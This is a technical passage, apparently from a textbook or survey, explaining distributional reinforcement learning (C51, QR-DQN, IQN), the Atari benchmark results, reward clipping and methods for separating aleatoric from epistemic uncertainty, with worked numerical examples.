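Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γ Z(S′, A′)

Here Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, R is the reward, S′ is the next state, and A′ is the action the policy takes there. The symbol =ᴰ means both sides have the same probability distribution. The randomness comes from the reward, the move to S′ and A′, and whatever happens afterwards. Taking the average of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

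In the three-state chain from the first section, one backward pass gives the full distribution of returns at every state. A return of 6 has probability 0.9 at C, 0.81 at B and 0.729 at A, and the means and variances follow from these probabilities.

Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, repeatedly applying the distributional Bellman equation makes any starting guess converge to the true distribution of returns. They measure the remaining gap with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

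The guarantee weakens when the agent is also improving its policy. At c = 14, the safe and risky actions are both worth 4, so a state that leads to this choice has a value of 4 whichever action the agent prefers. Its return distribution, however, is either a single spike at 4 or two spikes at 6 and −14, and a tiny change in the estimates can switch the preferred action and therefore the distribution. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the averages still converge but the distributions may not.

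### C51: fixed returns, learned probabilities

Their algorithm, C51, modifies the deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning in which a neural network reads the game screen and outputs a value for each action. C51's network instead outputs 51 probabilities for each action. They belong to 51 fixed returns, spaced 0.4 apart from −10 to 10. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, an update has four steps:

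1. Compute the mean of each action's distribution in s′ and pick the action with the highest mean.
2. Multiply each of the 51 returns by γ and add r, leaving the probabilities as they are.
3. Project the result back onto the fixed returns. Anything beyond −10 or 10 moves to the nearest end, and the probability of each shifted return goes to its two neighbours on the grid, with the larger share to the closer one.
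4. Adjust the network to bring its prediction for action a in s closer to this target.

Suppose the agent is one step away from the running example's choice, with c = 5 and γ = 0.9, and that moving there pays nothing. To keep the numbers simple, let the fixed returns be the whole numbers from −10 to 10. The risky action has the higher mean, so its distribution supplies the target:

| Return of risky action | Probability | Discounted return | Projection |
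|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.36 to 6 and 0.54 to 5 |
| −5 | 0.1 | −4.5 | 0.05 to −4 and 0.05 to −5 |

The projected distribution keeps both peaks and has a mean of 4.41, exactly 0.9 × 4.9. Its standard deviation is 3.01 instead of 2.97, because splitting a probability between neighbours adds a little spread.

The loss in step 4 is the cross-entropy, −Σ mᵢ ln pᵢ, where mᵢ is the target probability of the i-th return and pᵢ is the predicted probability. The average loss is smallest when the predictions match the average target. If the agent learns the risky action directly, each try gives a target with all its probability at either 6 or −5, and the predicted probabilities settle at 0.9 for 6 and 0.1 for −5.

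Cross-entropy also limits the size of each update. C51 computes its probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates the network's raw outputs and divides them by their sum. The gradient for each raw output is the predicted probability minus the target probability, pᵢ − mᵢ, which never exceeds 1 in size, however large the penalty. With a squared-error loss, the gradient grows with the error, which is 9.9 when the agent expects 4.9 and receives −5.

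C51's fixed range of returns can make it overestimate an action's value. At c = 20, each failure has a return of −20, but C51 records it as −10, the bottom of its range. It therefore values the risky action at 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 4.4 instead of the true 3.4, and the agent wrongly chooses the risky action over the safe one.

### QR-DQN and IQN: learned quantiles

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, introduced QR-DQN, which fixes the probabilities and learns the returns instead. It learns 200 returns for each action and gives each one a probability of 1/200. It needs no preset range of returns and no projection onto a grid.

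Each learned return θ estimates the quantile at one level τ, the cut-off for the lowest fraction τ of outcomes. QR-DQN uses evenly spaced levels from 0.0025 to 0.9975. If u is the target minus the estimate, the quantile loss is

ρ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0

When the level τ is low, the loss penalizes an estimate that is too high much more than one that is too low, which pushes the estimate down towards the bad outcomes. Gradient descent with learning rate α raises θ by ατ if the target is at or above it, and lowers θ by α(1 − τ) if the target is below it.

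In the running example with c = 5, take ten quantiles at levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, with α = 0.1 and every estimate starting at 4. Two of them move as follows:

| Level τ | Move after a success | Move after a failure | Average move per try | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.005 | −5 |
| 0.55 | +0.055 | −0.045 | +0.045 | 6 |

The lowest estimate falls to −5 and the other nine rise to 6, so their average is the correct 4.9. The size of a move does not depend on the distance to the target, and the lowest estimate takes about 1,800 tries to fall from 4 to −5.

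In longer tasks, QR-DQN compares every estimate for the current state with every discounted estimate for the next state. It can also use the Huber loss, which is smooth near zero.

Quantile estimates can miss rare failures altogether. With only four quantiles, the lowest level is 0.125. The risky action fails less often than that, so all four estimates settle at 6 and the agent values the action at 6 whatever the penalty. QR-DQN's 200 quantiles reduce the lowest level to 0.0025, which is still too high for the action in the previous section that fails once in a thousand tries with a penalty of 1,400. With the plain quantile loss, every estimate for that action converges to 6, although its true value is about 4.6, and more data would not correct the error.

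*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) replaced the fixed levels with a level τ that the network, IQN, takes as an extra input. IQN outputs the corresponding quantile for each action. It converts τ into features, multiplies them by the features extracted from the screen, and passes the product through its final layers. Training draws random levels for the current and next states and applies the quantile loss to every pair of levels, one from each state.

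To choose an action, IQN averages the outputs at 32 random levels. In the running example, a perfectly trained network outputs −5 for levels below 0.1 and 6 for levels above it. If six or more of the 32 levels fall below 0.1, the average drops below 4 and the agent picks the safe action. This happens in about 9% of choices, even though the network has learned the distribution exactly. In an informal check on Atari, Dabney and colleagues did not find IQN sensitive to the number of levels. (Drawing only low levels makes the agent risk-averse, which the section on self-driving cars takes up.)

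### The original Atari scores

The researchers tested all three algorithms on 57 games from the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs games for the Atari 2600 console. C51 and QR-DQN kept most of DQN's network and training procedure, and their designers tuned them on five of the games. Each agent trained for 200 million frames per game, about 38 days of play at normal speed. The researchers paused training at regular intervals to evaluate the agent, and reported its best evaluation score in each game as a percentage of a human baseline.

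| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Training runs per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% | 1 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 1 |
| QR-DQN | 864% | 193% | 3 |
| IQN | 1,019% | 218% | 5 |
| Rainbow | 1,189% | 230% | 2 |

Rainbow combines C51 with five other improvements to DQN. The QR-DQN figures come from a rerun in the IQN paper; the original QR-DQN paper reported a mean of 915% and a median of 211%.

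A few games dominate the means. Bellemare and colleagues first gave C51's mean as 1,010%, then corrected it to 701% because episodes of one game, Atlantis, had run past the usual 30-minute limit. The median did not change. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that reporting each agent's best evaluation also inflates the scores. The same selection effect makes the highest of several noisy value estimates too high. The improvement over DQN is still hard to dismiss, since C51 scored higher in 50 of the 57 games.

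### Distributional critics in 2025 and 2026

These Atari results are old, but researchers still use distributional critics, often to train simulated robots. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics*, learn the quantile function with a generative model that works in many small steps, and report better results than earlier distributional critics. *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics* (2025) uses flow matching, a related technique, and finds that a critic based on flow matching alone is unstable and that distributional training fixes this. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) also trains the critic to predict how returns change with the action, because the actor learns from that slope.

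*Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) applies quantile regression to another setting, offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try actions for itself.

*DFPO* (2026) uses a distributional critic in the later training of language models. It computes a temporal-difference error at each quantile by subtracting quantiles of the same rank. Suppose an agent moves, without reward or discounting, to the state where it will take the risky action. The distributions before and after the move are identical, so the error is zero at every quantile, and the move gets no credit or blame for the risky action's still unknown outcome.

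### Chance in a deterministic console

Atari games are an unusual setting for studying randomness because in almost all of them, the same sequence of actions always leads to the same result. The console had no source of random numbers, as Machado and colleagues explain, and the Arcade Learning Environment starts each game in the same state.

Bellemare and colleagues list three reasons returns can still look random to the agent. Different situations can look the same on screen, the agent's policy keeps changing during training, and the network's estimates contain errors. Pong is an example of the first, because the exact timing of a reward depends on memory registers that the agent cannot see. Over five consecutive frames, C51 predicted a distribution of returns with two peaks, one for the reward having already arrived and one for it still to come. An agent that could read the registers would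 be free of this uncertainty, like the agent with a warning light in the first section.

The projection step adds spread of its own. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised to find that C51's distributions were often close to bell curves, even though the games are deterministic, and suspected the repeated rounding of discounted returns. With returns spaced 0.4 apart, each projection adds a variance of up to 0.04. At DQN's discount factor of 0.99, this accumulates to at most 0.04/(1 − 0.99²), or about 2.0. A C51 agent could therefore predict a standard deviation of up to 1.4, on a scale from −10 to 10, in a game with no chance at all. (A later section compares learned distributions with real outcomes.)

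Determinism also lets an agent score well by memorizing. Machado and colleagues demonstrate this with the Brute, an algorithm that records sequences of actions and mostly replays the best one so far. Their remedy is sticky actions: at every frame, with probability 0.25, the environment repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A new action then takes effect a third of a frame late on average. The delay is slight, but it ruins a memorized sequence:

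| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Sticky actions add aleatoric uncertainty to the games. Bellemare and colleagues tested C51 in an environment that rejected a quarter of the agent's actions at random, and C51 still improved on DQN's mean score by 126% and its median score by 21.5%. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, turns sticky actions on by default. In the Dopamine tests, sticky actions usually lowered scores, but Rainbow still outscored DQN.

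### What reward clipping hides

Point values vary widely between Atari games, which makes it hard to find one learning rate for all of them. DQN therefore clips every reward to between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, which DQN counts as 1 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*). When most rewards lie outside the range, the agent learns to collect rewards often, regardless of their size.

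Clipping also hides the size of failures. The table adds an action that pays 6 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05:

| Action | True value | Value with clipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Risky, c = 5 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| Risky, c = 20 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Pays 6 or −100 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The clipped agent is too cautious at c = 5, where it picks the safe action over a better one. When the safe action is unavailable, it takes too much risk, preferring the gamble with the penalty of 100 to either version of the risky action. A distributional agent trained on clipped rewards makes the same mistakes. Clipping turns penalties of 5 and 20 into −1, so the two versions of the risky action have identical return distributions.

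Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art as an alternative to reward clipping. It keeps the original rewards but rescales the learning targets to have a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1, and adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay the same when the scale changes. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained agents that each played all 57 games. With Pop-Art, the median score was 110% of human performance with clipping and 101% without it. Without Pop-Art, the median was about 60% with clipping and close to 0% without it.

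Another option is to compress large targets with a squashing function. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as the dominant method for unclipped Atari rewards at the time. Squashing can distort values when outcomes are random. If an agent averages the square roots of returns and then squares the result, it values the risky action with c = 0 at (0.9 × √6)² = 4.86 instead of 5.4.

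Clipping nevertheless works well in Atari. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) finds that clipping gives a higher mean score than the alternatives it tested, and explains that in many of the games a player does well by collecting many rewards, whatever their size. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that clipping can produce worse policies in tasks where the number of rewards is a poor substitute for their sum.

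### Why the scores rise

C51, QR-DQN and the standard version of IQN learn how risky each action is but choose actions by mean return alone, so it is puzzling that they outscore DQN. Bellemare and colleagues suggested several reasons, including steadier learning when the policy keeps changing, a richer set of predictions for the network to learn from, and a loss that is easier to minimize.

Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether knowing the distribution helps in itself by giving an ordinary learner and a distributional learner the same experience. They proved that, for agents that store a separate entry for each state and action, the standard updates keep the two learners' means equal at every step.

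In the running example with c = 5, suppose a distributional learner has the correct probabilities, 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure, and a learning rate of 0.1. After a failure, it keeps 90% of its old distribution and puts the other 10% on the new outcome. The probabilities become 0.81 and 0.19, and the mean falls from 4.9 to 3.91. An ordinary learner moves from 4.9 to 4.9 + 0.1 × (−5 − 4.9), which is also 3.91. Both learners therefore make the same choices, and representing the two peaks gives the distributional learner no advantage.

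The equality also holds for some linear models, but Lyle and colleagues prove that it can fail with nonlinear ones such as neural networks. In their experiments on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the ordinary learner was faster with a linear model. C51 generally did better with a small neural network, although both eventually reached the same score. A distributional variant without C51's softmax did worse than C51. They conclude that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in the network's early layers and from the softmax.

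The same result holds for planning. *Reinforcement Learning under State and Outcome Uncertainty* (Preuett, Zhang and Ahmad, 2025) compared a distributional planner with an ordinary one on two small tasks in which the agent cannot see the full state. When both planners chose actions by their mean return, their values agreed almost exactly, and the distributional planner took longer.

These proofs do not cover QR-DQN, whose updates can differ from ordinary ones even when values are stored in a table. If the ten quantiles from the earlier example are already correct, one more failure lowers their mean by only 0.04, while it lowers the ordinary learner's estimate by 0.99. Some of QR-DQN's advantage may therefore come from reacting less to unusual outcomes, though this also means it can miss very rare failures.

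One plausible explanation for the gains is that distributional networks learn better representations. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains that a network trained only on means doesn't need to distinguish two states with the same value, whereas a distributional network does if their returns are spread differently. At c = 14, for example, the safe and risky actions are both worth 4, so only the distributional network must learn features that distinguish them. Those features could be useful later, when the policy changes and the values are no longer equal.

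Dabney and colleagues tried to test this idea with IQN. If the benefit came from the extra predictions, they expected it to disappear when each update used only one random quantile. On six games, using more quantiles sped up early learning, but the agent with one quantile still ended up with about three times DQN's score. This result is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems, because the sampled quantile changes from one update to the next, so the network still has to learn the whole distribution over time.

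A simpler experiment by Bellemare and colleagues suggests that the loss itself helps. They tried a version of C51 with only two fixed returns. Its single probability determines the mean, so it cannot represent risk separately from value, but it still beat DQN in three of the five games they used for tuning. Lyle and colleagues also cite a study of prediction by Imani and White, in which a distributional loss gave more accurate predictions than squared error even when the features were fixed.

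There is little recent evidence on how much learning the whole distribution helps. *FLAG* (2026), which presents a method for simulated robot control, tested replacing the method's distributional critic with an ordinary one on a task where a simulated dog learns to run. The normalized score fell from 0.680 to 0.576 over five runs, with slightly overlapping confidence intervals. The comparison does not show whether any benefit came from better features or a better loss.

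An agent can raise its average score by taking risk into account when it chooses actions. Dabney and colleagues found that risk-averse versions of IQN scored much higher than standard IQN in Asterix and Assault, possibly because cautious agents stay alive longer and collect more points. The more cautious of the two versions they tested did somewhat worse in Q*bert and Space Invaders.

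## Telling bad luck from lack of data on a windy ledge

A learned return distribution can be wide because of aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty or both. An agent that should avoid risks but still explore has to measure the two separately. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Clements, Robaglia and colleagues proposed a way to do this with two neural networks. In a 2020 revision, they tried it on a small grid with a windy ledge.

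### The ledge

The grid has two rows of five cells. Each step gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 10. On the risky route, wind has a 5% chance of knocking the agent off the ledge. The risky route has an average return of 4.8, and the safe route always has a return of 4.

These figures fit a layout with the start and the goal at opposite ends of the same row. The safe route crosses to the other row, runs along it and comes back, which takes six steps and returns 10 − 6 = 4. The direct route takes four steps and returns 6 if the agent stays on its feet. To get the average, assume that the wind blows in each of the three cells between start and goal, that a fall ends the episode with no extra penalty, and that there is no discounting:

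| Outcome of the direct route | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the first windy cell | 0.050 | −1 |
| Fall in the second | 0.048 | −2 |
| Fall in the third | 0.045 | −3 |
| Reach the goal | 0.857 | 6 |

The ledge's mean return is 4.86, close to the 4.8 in the paper, and its standard deviation is 2.80. The agent falls on 14.3% of its crossings. As in the running example, the reward is 6 for success on the risky option and 4 for the safe option, so a risk-neutral agent takes the ledge. An agent that subtracts k standard deviations from the mean switches to the safe route once k exceeds about 0.31. At k = 0.5, the ledge scores 3.46.

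### Why one network is not enough

QR-DQN, from the previous section, learns a set of quantiles of the return for each action. Their spread can measure risk only after the agent has tried the action. Before then, the quantiles come from the network's starting weights, so their spread contains no information about the wind.

Clements and colleagues put a posterior distribution over the network's weights θ. Let yᵢ(θ) be the i-th quantile estimate of a network with weights θ. If both the quantile and the network are random draws, the law of total variance from the first section gives

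Var(y) = varᵢ( E_θ[yᵢ] ) + Eᵢ[ var_θ(yᵢ) ]

The first term, the aleatoric variance, is the spread of the quantiles after each has been averaged over all plausible networks. The second term, the epistemic variance, is how much each quantile varies across plausible networks, averaged over the quantiles.

The same total also equals the average spread within one network plus the variance of the networks' means. The spread within one network is therefore, on average, the aleatoric variance plus the epistemic variance, minus the variance of the means. If the errors in different quantiles are independent, averaging 200 quantiles nearly cancels them, and the variance of the means is only 1/200 of the epistemic variance. A single network's spread then includes 99.5% of the epistemic variance, which can't be separated from the variance caused by the wind using that network's output alone.

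### Two networks

The method trains two networks, A and B, as separate draws from the posterior. Each network has its own random weights as an anchor, and its loss includes a penalty for moving away from them. With little data, the penalty keeps each network near its anchor, so the two disagree. As data accumulates, the data outweighs the penalty and the networks come to agree.

The two estimates are

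epistemic variance ≈ ½ × the average over i of [ yᵢ(A) − yᵢ(B) ]²

aleatoric variance ≈ the covariance of yᵢ(A) and yᵢ(B) across the quantiles i

The half is needed because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw. For the covariance, each estimate can be written as its average over all plausible networks plus an error. The errors of A and B are independent and average to zero, so every product that includes an error also averages to zero. This leaves the variance of the averages across quantiles, which is the aleatoric variance. Both estimators are therefore correct on average.

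Here is an example with three quantiles, where both networks have a mean of 5:

| Quantile | Network A | Network B | Product of deviations from the mean | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 3 | (−4) × (−2) = 8 | 4 |
| Middle | 6 | 4 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 4 |
| High | 8 | 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0 |

The aleatoric estimate is (8 − 1 + 9)/3 = 5.33 and the epistemic estimate is half of 8/3, or 1.33. The variances within the two networks are 8.67 and 4.67. Their average, 6.67, is exactly the sum of the two estimates because the means are equal.

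Three quantiles give very noisy estimates, and the covariance can even be negative. More quantiles help if their errors are uncorrelated. Clements and colleagues calculate that, with independent normal errors, an epistemic estimate from 200 quantiles is usually within about 8% of the true value.

Correlated errors are a danger because all the quantiles come from the same network. If both networks overestimate every quantile, they disagree too little and the agent looks better informed than it is. In a toy regression problem, networks with 10 neurons per layer had strongly correlated outputs and gave poor estimates. With 100 neurons per layer, a single network with 20 outputs came close to an ensemble of 20 networks.

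### How the agent chooses

The uncertainty-aware DQN, or UA-DQN, uses both estimates. For each action it draws a random score and then takes the action with the highest score:

score(a) is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(a) − λσ_aleatoric(a) and standard deviation βσ_epistemic(a)

Here μ(a) is the estimated average return. The deduction works as in the mean-minus-spread score from the first section, with λ in place of k. The random draw is a form of Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on one plausible guess at a time. The agent still tries a low-scoring action while it is unsure about it, but less often as its uncertainty shrinks.

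Suppose the agent already knows the safe route, its estimates of μ and σ_aleatoric for the ledge happen to be right, λ = 0.5 and β = 1. The chance that it picks the ledge depends on the remaining doubt:

| Epistemic standard deviation | Chance of choosing the ledge |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 39% |
| 1.0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% |

If the agent used the aleatoric spread of 2.80 for the random draw instead, it would choose the ledge 42% of the time. This figure would never fall, because more data does not make the wind less variable. The agent would keep trying the ledge to gather information it already had.

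Clements and colleagues compared agents by their falls during training and concluded that UA-DQN learned safely. The calculated rates below help show what each part of the rule contributes. They are for agents that have finished learning and choose a whole route at the start. The ε-greedy agents pick a route at random a tenth of the time.

| Penalty for aleatoric spread | Exploration | Calculated falls per 1,000 episodes |
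|---|---|---|
| None | ε-greedy | 135 |
| None | Epistemic sampling | 143 |
| λ = 0.5 | ε-greedy | 7 |
| λ = 0.5 | Aleatoric sampling | 60 |
| λ = 0.5 | Epistemic sampling | 0 |

The penalty accounts for most of the reduction in falls, and epistemic sampling prevents the falls that random exploration would keep causing. Without the penalty, better exploration makes an agent fall slightly more often, because the agent takes the ledge every time. Even the most cautious agent has to learn about the wind from falls, and it has a 21% chance of crossing ten times without one.

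Caution and exploration can also be useful separately. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, UA-DQN with λ = 0 outperformed other versions of DQN, so its advantage there cannot have come from the deduction for risk.

The standard deviation counts good surprises as risk, as the first section described. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps the ensemble's disagreement as the epistemic part but measures the aleatoric part as the variance of the lower-tail quantiles alone. That variance can be small even when the outcomes in the tail are bad. On the ledge, the worst tenth of outcomes are all falls, and their standard deviation is only 0.62, so a route that reliably ends badly one time in ten looks almost free of risk. The driving method chooses its actions by CVaR, which does reflect how bad the tail is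 and equals −2.4 for the worst tenth on the ledge.

### Learning effort wasted on noise

In the noisy TV, a well-known thought experiment from exploration research, an agent that seeks out surprises finds a screen showing random static and never leaves, because the next image is always surprising. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* that prioritized experience replay, a standard training technique, has the same flaw. Deep Q-learning stores past transitions and learns from them repeatedly. Prioritized replay picks transitions with large temporal-difference errors more often, even when an error is large because the outcome was random rather than because the estimate was wrong.

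The simplest test has five actions that all give an average reward of 2, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. Once the estimates are correct, the typical error is still 21 times as large for the noisiest action as for the least noisy one. Replay prioritized by error therefore keeps sampling the noisiest action, even though there is nothing left to learn from it.

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues instead rank transitions by information gain, the expected reduction in doubt from one more sample. If the current doubt about a mean has variance E and each sample has noise variance A, one sample reduces the variance of the doubt from E to EA/(E + A). The reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is

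½ log(1 + E/A)

With E = 1, this is 2.31 for the least noisy action and 0.10 for the noisiest, so the same amount of doubt deserves more attention when the data is less noisy.

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues estimate E as the disagreement in an ensemble plus the squared distance from the average estimate to the target. The distance catches cases where all the networks give the same wrong estimate. But it also includes noise, because the target is a random draw. Even when the estimate is perfect, the squared distance averages A instead of zero. Dividing by A partly corrects for this. The priority of a well-learned action no longer depends on how noisy it is, but it still does not fall to zero. This probably helps explain why E alone gave unsatisfactory results in practice.

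In a grid with very noisy rewards near the start and a large, certain reward at the end, replay by error concentrated on the noisy cells. Replay by information gain favoured the later part of the route, and the agent learned faster. On 57 Atari games, an ensemble of ten QR-DQN predictors had a higher median score, averaged over three runs, with replay by information gain than with replay by error. The ensemble was identical in both cases, so the improvement came from the choice of transitions to replay.

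There is weaker evidence that separating the uncertainties improves exploration in Atari. In an earlier version of their paper, Clements and colleagues used both estimates for information-directed sampling, which weighs an action's expected loss against the information it would provide. On four games, their agent beat Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble method, but did no better than plain QR-DQN with ε-greedy exploration.

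### Other ways to separate the two

Some methods learn a model of the environment and separate the two kinds of uncertainty within that model. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) gives a neural network an extra random input z, which stands for whatever the agent cannot observe or predict. The network's weights W are uncertain too. The spread in the network's outputs when z varies and one draw of W is held fixed is aleatoric, and differences between draws of W are epistemic.

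After ten tries with one failure, and with c = 0, the first section's Bayesian agent has a predictive variance of 5.0 for the next return. Of this, 0.4 comes from uncertainty about the failure rate and 4.6 from chance, averaged over the plausible rates. The environment's true aleatoric variance is 3.24, so with little data, even a correct decomposition of the agent's beliefs can give the wrong value.

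Depeweg and colleagues used the decomposition to decide which data to collect next. In one test task, called wet-chicken, an agent that goes over the far edge lands back at the start. Epistemic uncertainty was highest near that edge, although the data was sparsest in another corner, because an abrupt change in outcomes takes more data to learn. After 150 rounds, collecting data by epistemic uncertainty gave a test log-likelihood of 1.18 (higher is better), against 0.57 for collecting by total uncertainty. In a task with two equally likely outcomes, the two criteria did about equally well because both kinds of uncertainty were high for the same inputs.

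In *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017), the same researchers penalized only the epistemic part when choosing a policy, the reverse of what UA-DQN does. Their agent learned from a fixed batch of records and could not collect more, so an unfamiliar action risked model error without giving it a chance to learn. On a simulated industrial system, this penalty gave a better trade-off between cost and model error than penalizing the total spread. On the ledge, such an agent would avoid a route missing from its records but would take the windy one once it had enough data about it. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also works from fixed data. It treats the spread among several value functions as epistemic uncertainty and uses it to define a set of plausible values that the policy should be robust to.

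Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, added four kinds of uncertainty estimate to DQN:

- Dropout compares several predictions from one network, each with different parts switched off.
- An ensemble compares several independently trained networks.
- Deep kernel learning fits a Gaussian process, a model whose doubt grows with distance from its data, to features that a network extracts.
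- An evidential network outputs a distribution over possible return distributions, along with a measure of how much similar data it has seen.

They trained the agents on three control tasks, with five runs each:

| Method | Did doubt shrink during training? | Separate estimates? | Detection of meaningless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | No | Yes | Poor |
| Ensemble | No | Yes | Poor |
| Deep kernel learning | No | No | Very good |
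| Evidential network | Yes | Yes | Very good |

All three methods with separate estimates learned much faster when they explored by sampling from the epistemic distribution than when they sampled from the aleatoric one. Epistemic sampling was also more robust when Charpentier and colleagues disturbed the states, actions or transitions after training.

The ensemble result casts some doubt on UA-DQN, which relies on disagreement between networks, but it may not apply because UA-DQN ties its networks to random anchors. The tasks also limit what the comparison can show about aleatoric estimates. CartPole, for instance, has deterministic physics, so most of its "aleatoric" spread, as in Atari, does not come from chance in the environment. The experiment shows that this spread is a poor guide to exploration, but it does not show that the method would measure real wind correctly.

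### What bootstrapping does to the separation

The proof for the two-network estimators treats the learning targets as given. In Q-learning, the bootstrapped part of the target is itself in doubt.

The 2019 version of the method trains both networks on the average of their two estimates. Suppose a state leads with certainty, and without reward or discounting, to the state in the three-quantile example. The common target is then 2, 5 and 8. If both networks fit it exactly, they agree completely:

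| | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Later state | 5.33 | 1.33 |
| State one step earlier | 6.00 | 0 |

One step earlier, the agent is just as unsure of the outcome, but the epistemic estimate has dropped to zero and half of it has moved into the aleatoric estimate. An agent that penalizes aleatoric uncertainty and explores where epistemic uncertainty is high would treat this lack of knowledge as a risk to avoid. The error shrinks if the agent eventually learns the later state well, but exploration matters most before then. The 2020 revision accordingly describes its estimates as one-step uncertainties. The claim that the two kinds of uncertainty separate cleanly holds for a fixed target but not for the full return.

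Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, explain that doubt about a value has to include doubt about its target. They use the uncertainty Bellman equation, which passes an upper bound u on the epistemic variance backwards:

u(s, a) = η(s, a) + γ² × the average of u(s′, a′) over the policy's next actions

Here η is the uncertainty about the immediate reward and transition that comes from lack of data. The equation has the same form as Sobel's equation for the variance of the return, but it passes back uncertainty due to lack of data instead of variance due to chance. In the example above, η is zero and the equation correctly passes 1.33 back to the earlier state.

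Most of the total variance can be inherited from the next state. If a state always leads back to itself and γ = 0.9, a local variance of 1 accumulates to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. An estimate that ignores the target's variance would leave out about four fifths of that total.

*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that uncertainty methods in reinforcement learning work in practice but lack convergence guarantees. In *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025) prove one such guarantee for agents that repeatedly infer a distribution over values from the current targets, then use it as the new targets. If the data are fixed and the added noise does not depend on the targets, this process converges to the same distribution from any starting point. When the agent evaluates a fixed policy and the noise averages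 zero, the mean of that distribution is the ordinary value.

The distribution can converge and still be inaccurate, because its width depends on the noise the designer assumes. Van der Vaart and colleagues also show that Thompson sampling brings back the overestimation from the roulette experiment, because the agent uses the same random draw to pick the action and to set its target. Their remedy, like van Hasselt's, is a second, independent sample. Checking whether learned uncertainty matches real outcomes requires experiments, such as the audit in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026).

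## Checking learned risk against real outcomes in small Atari games

A researcher can check a predicted return distribution by restarting a simulator from the same state thousands of times and measuring how the returns vary. Repeated runs are necessary because each playthrough produces only one return. *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, 2026) did this for 33 agents on three MinAtar games (Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix). Fifteen used QR-DQN, nine used C51 and nine used IQN. The games are stochastic because objects appear at random and sticky actions repeat the previous move with probability 0.1.

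### When two actions trade off risk

Prasad wanted to know whether an agent's two best actions really differ in risk in the way its learned distributions suggest. The measure is the excess Wasserstein gap:

excess = W₁(Z₁, Z₂) − |μ₁ − μ₂|

Z₁ and Z₂ are the return distributions of the two actions, with means μ₁ and μ₂. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance. For distributions made of equally weighted quantiles, it is the average absolute difference between quantiles of the same rank.

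The table compares two actions with the safe action from the running example, which always pays 4. Each distribution has ten quantiles.

| Action | Quantile differences from the safe action | W₁ | Difference in means | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 4 with probability 0.9, otherwise 24 | nine of 0, one of +20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Risky, c = 5 | nine of +2, one of −9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The first action is at least as good as the safe one at every quantile. None of the quantile differences is negative, so their average absolute value equals the difference in means, and the excess is zero. The safe action cannot score higher on CVaR or on any other measure that always improves when returns improve.

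The risky action is better at nine quantiles, which contribute +1.8, and worse at one, which contributes −0.9. These contributions partly cancel in the difference in means, but their sizes add up in the distance. The distance always exceeds the size of the difference in means by twice the size of the smaller contribution. When this excess is positive, each action is better in some part of the distribution, so a risk-averse agent and a risk-neutral one may choose differently.

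### Two thousand futures per action

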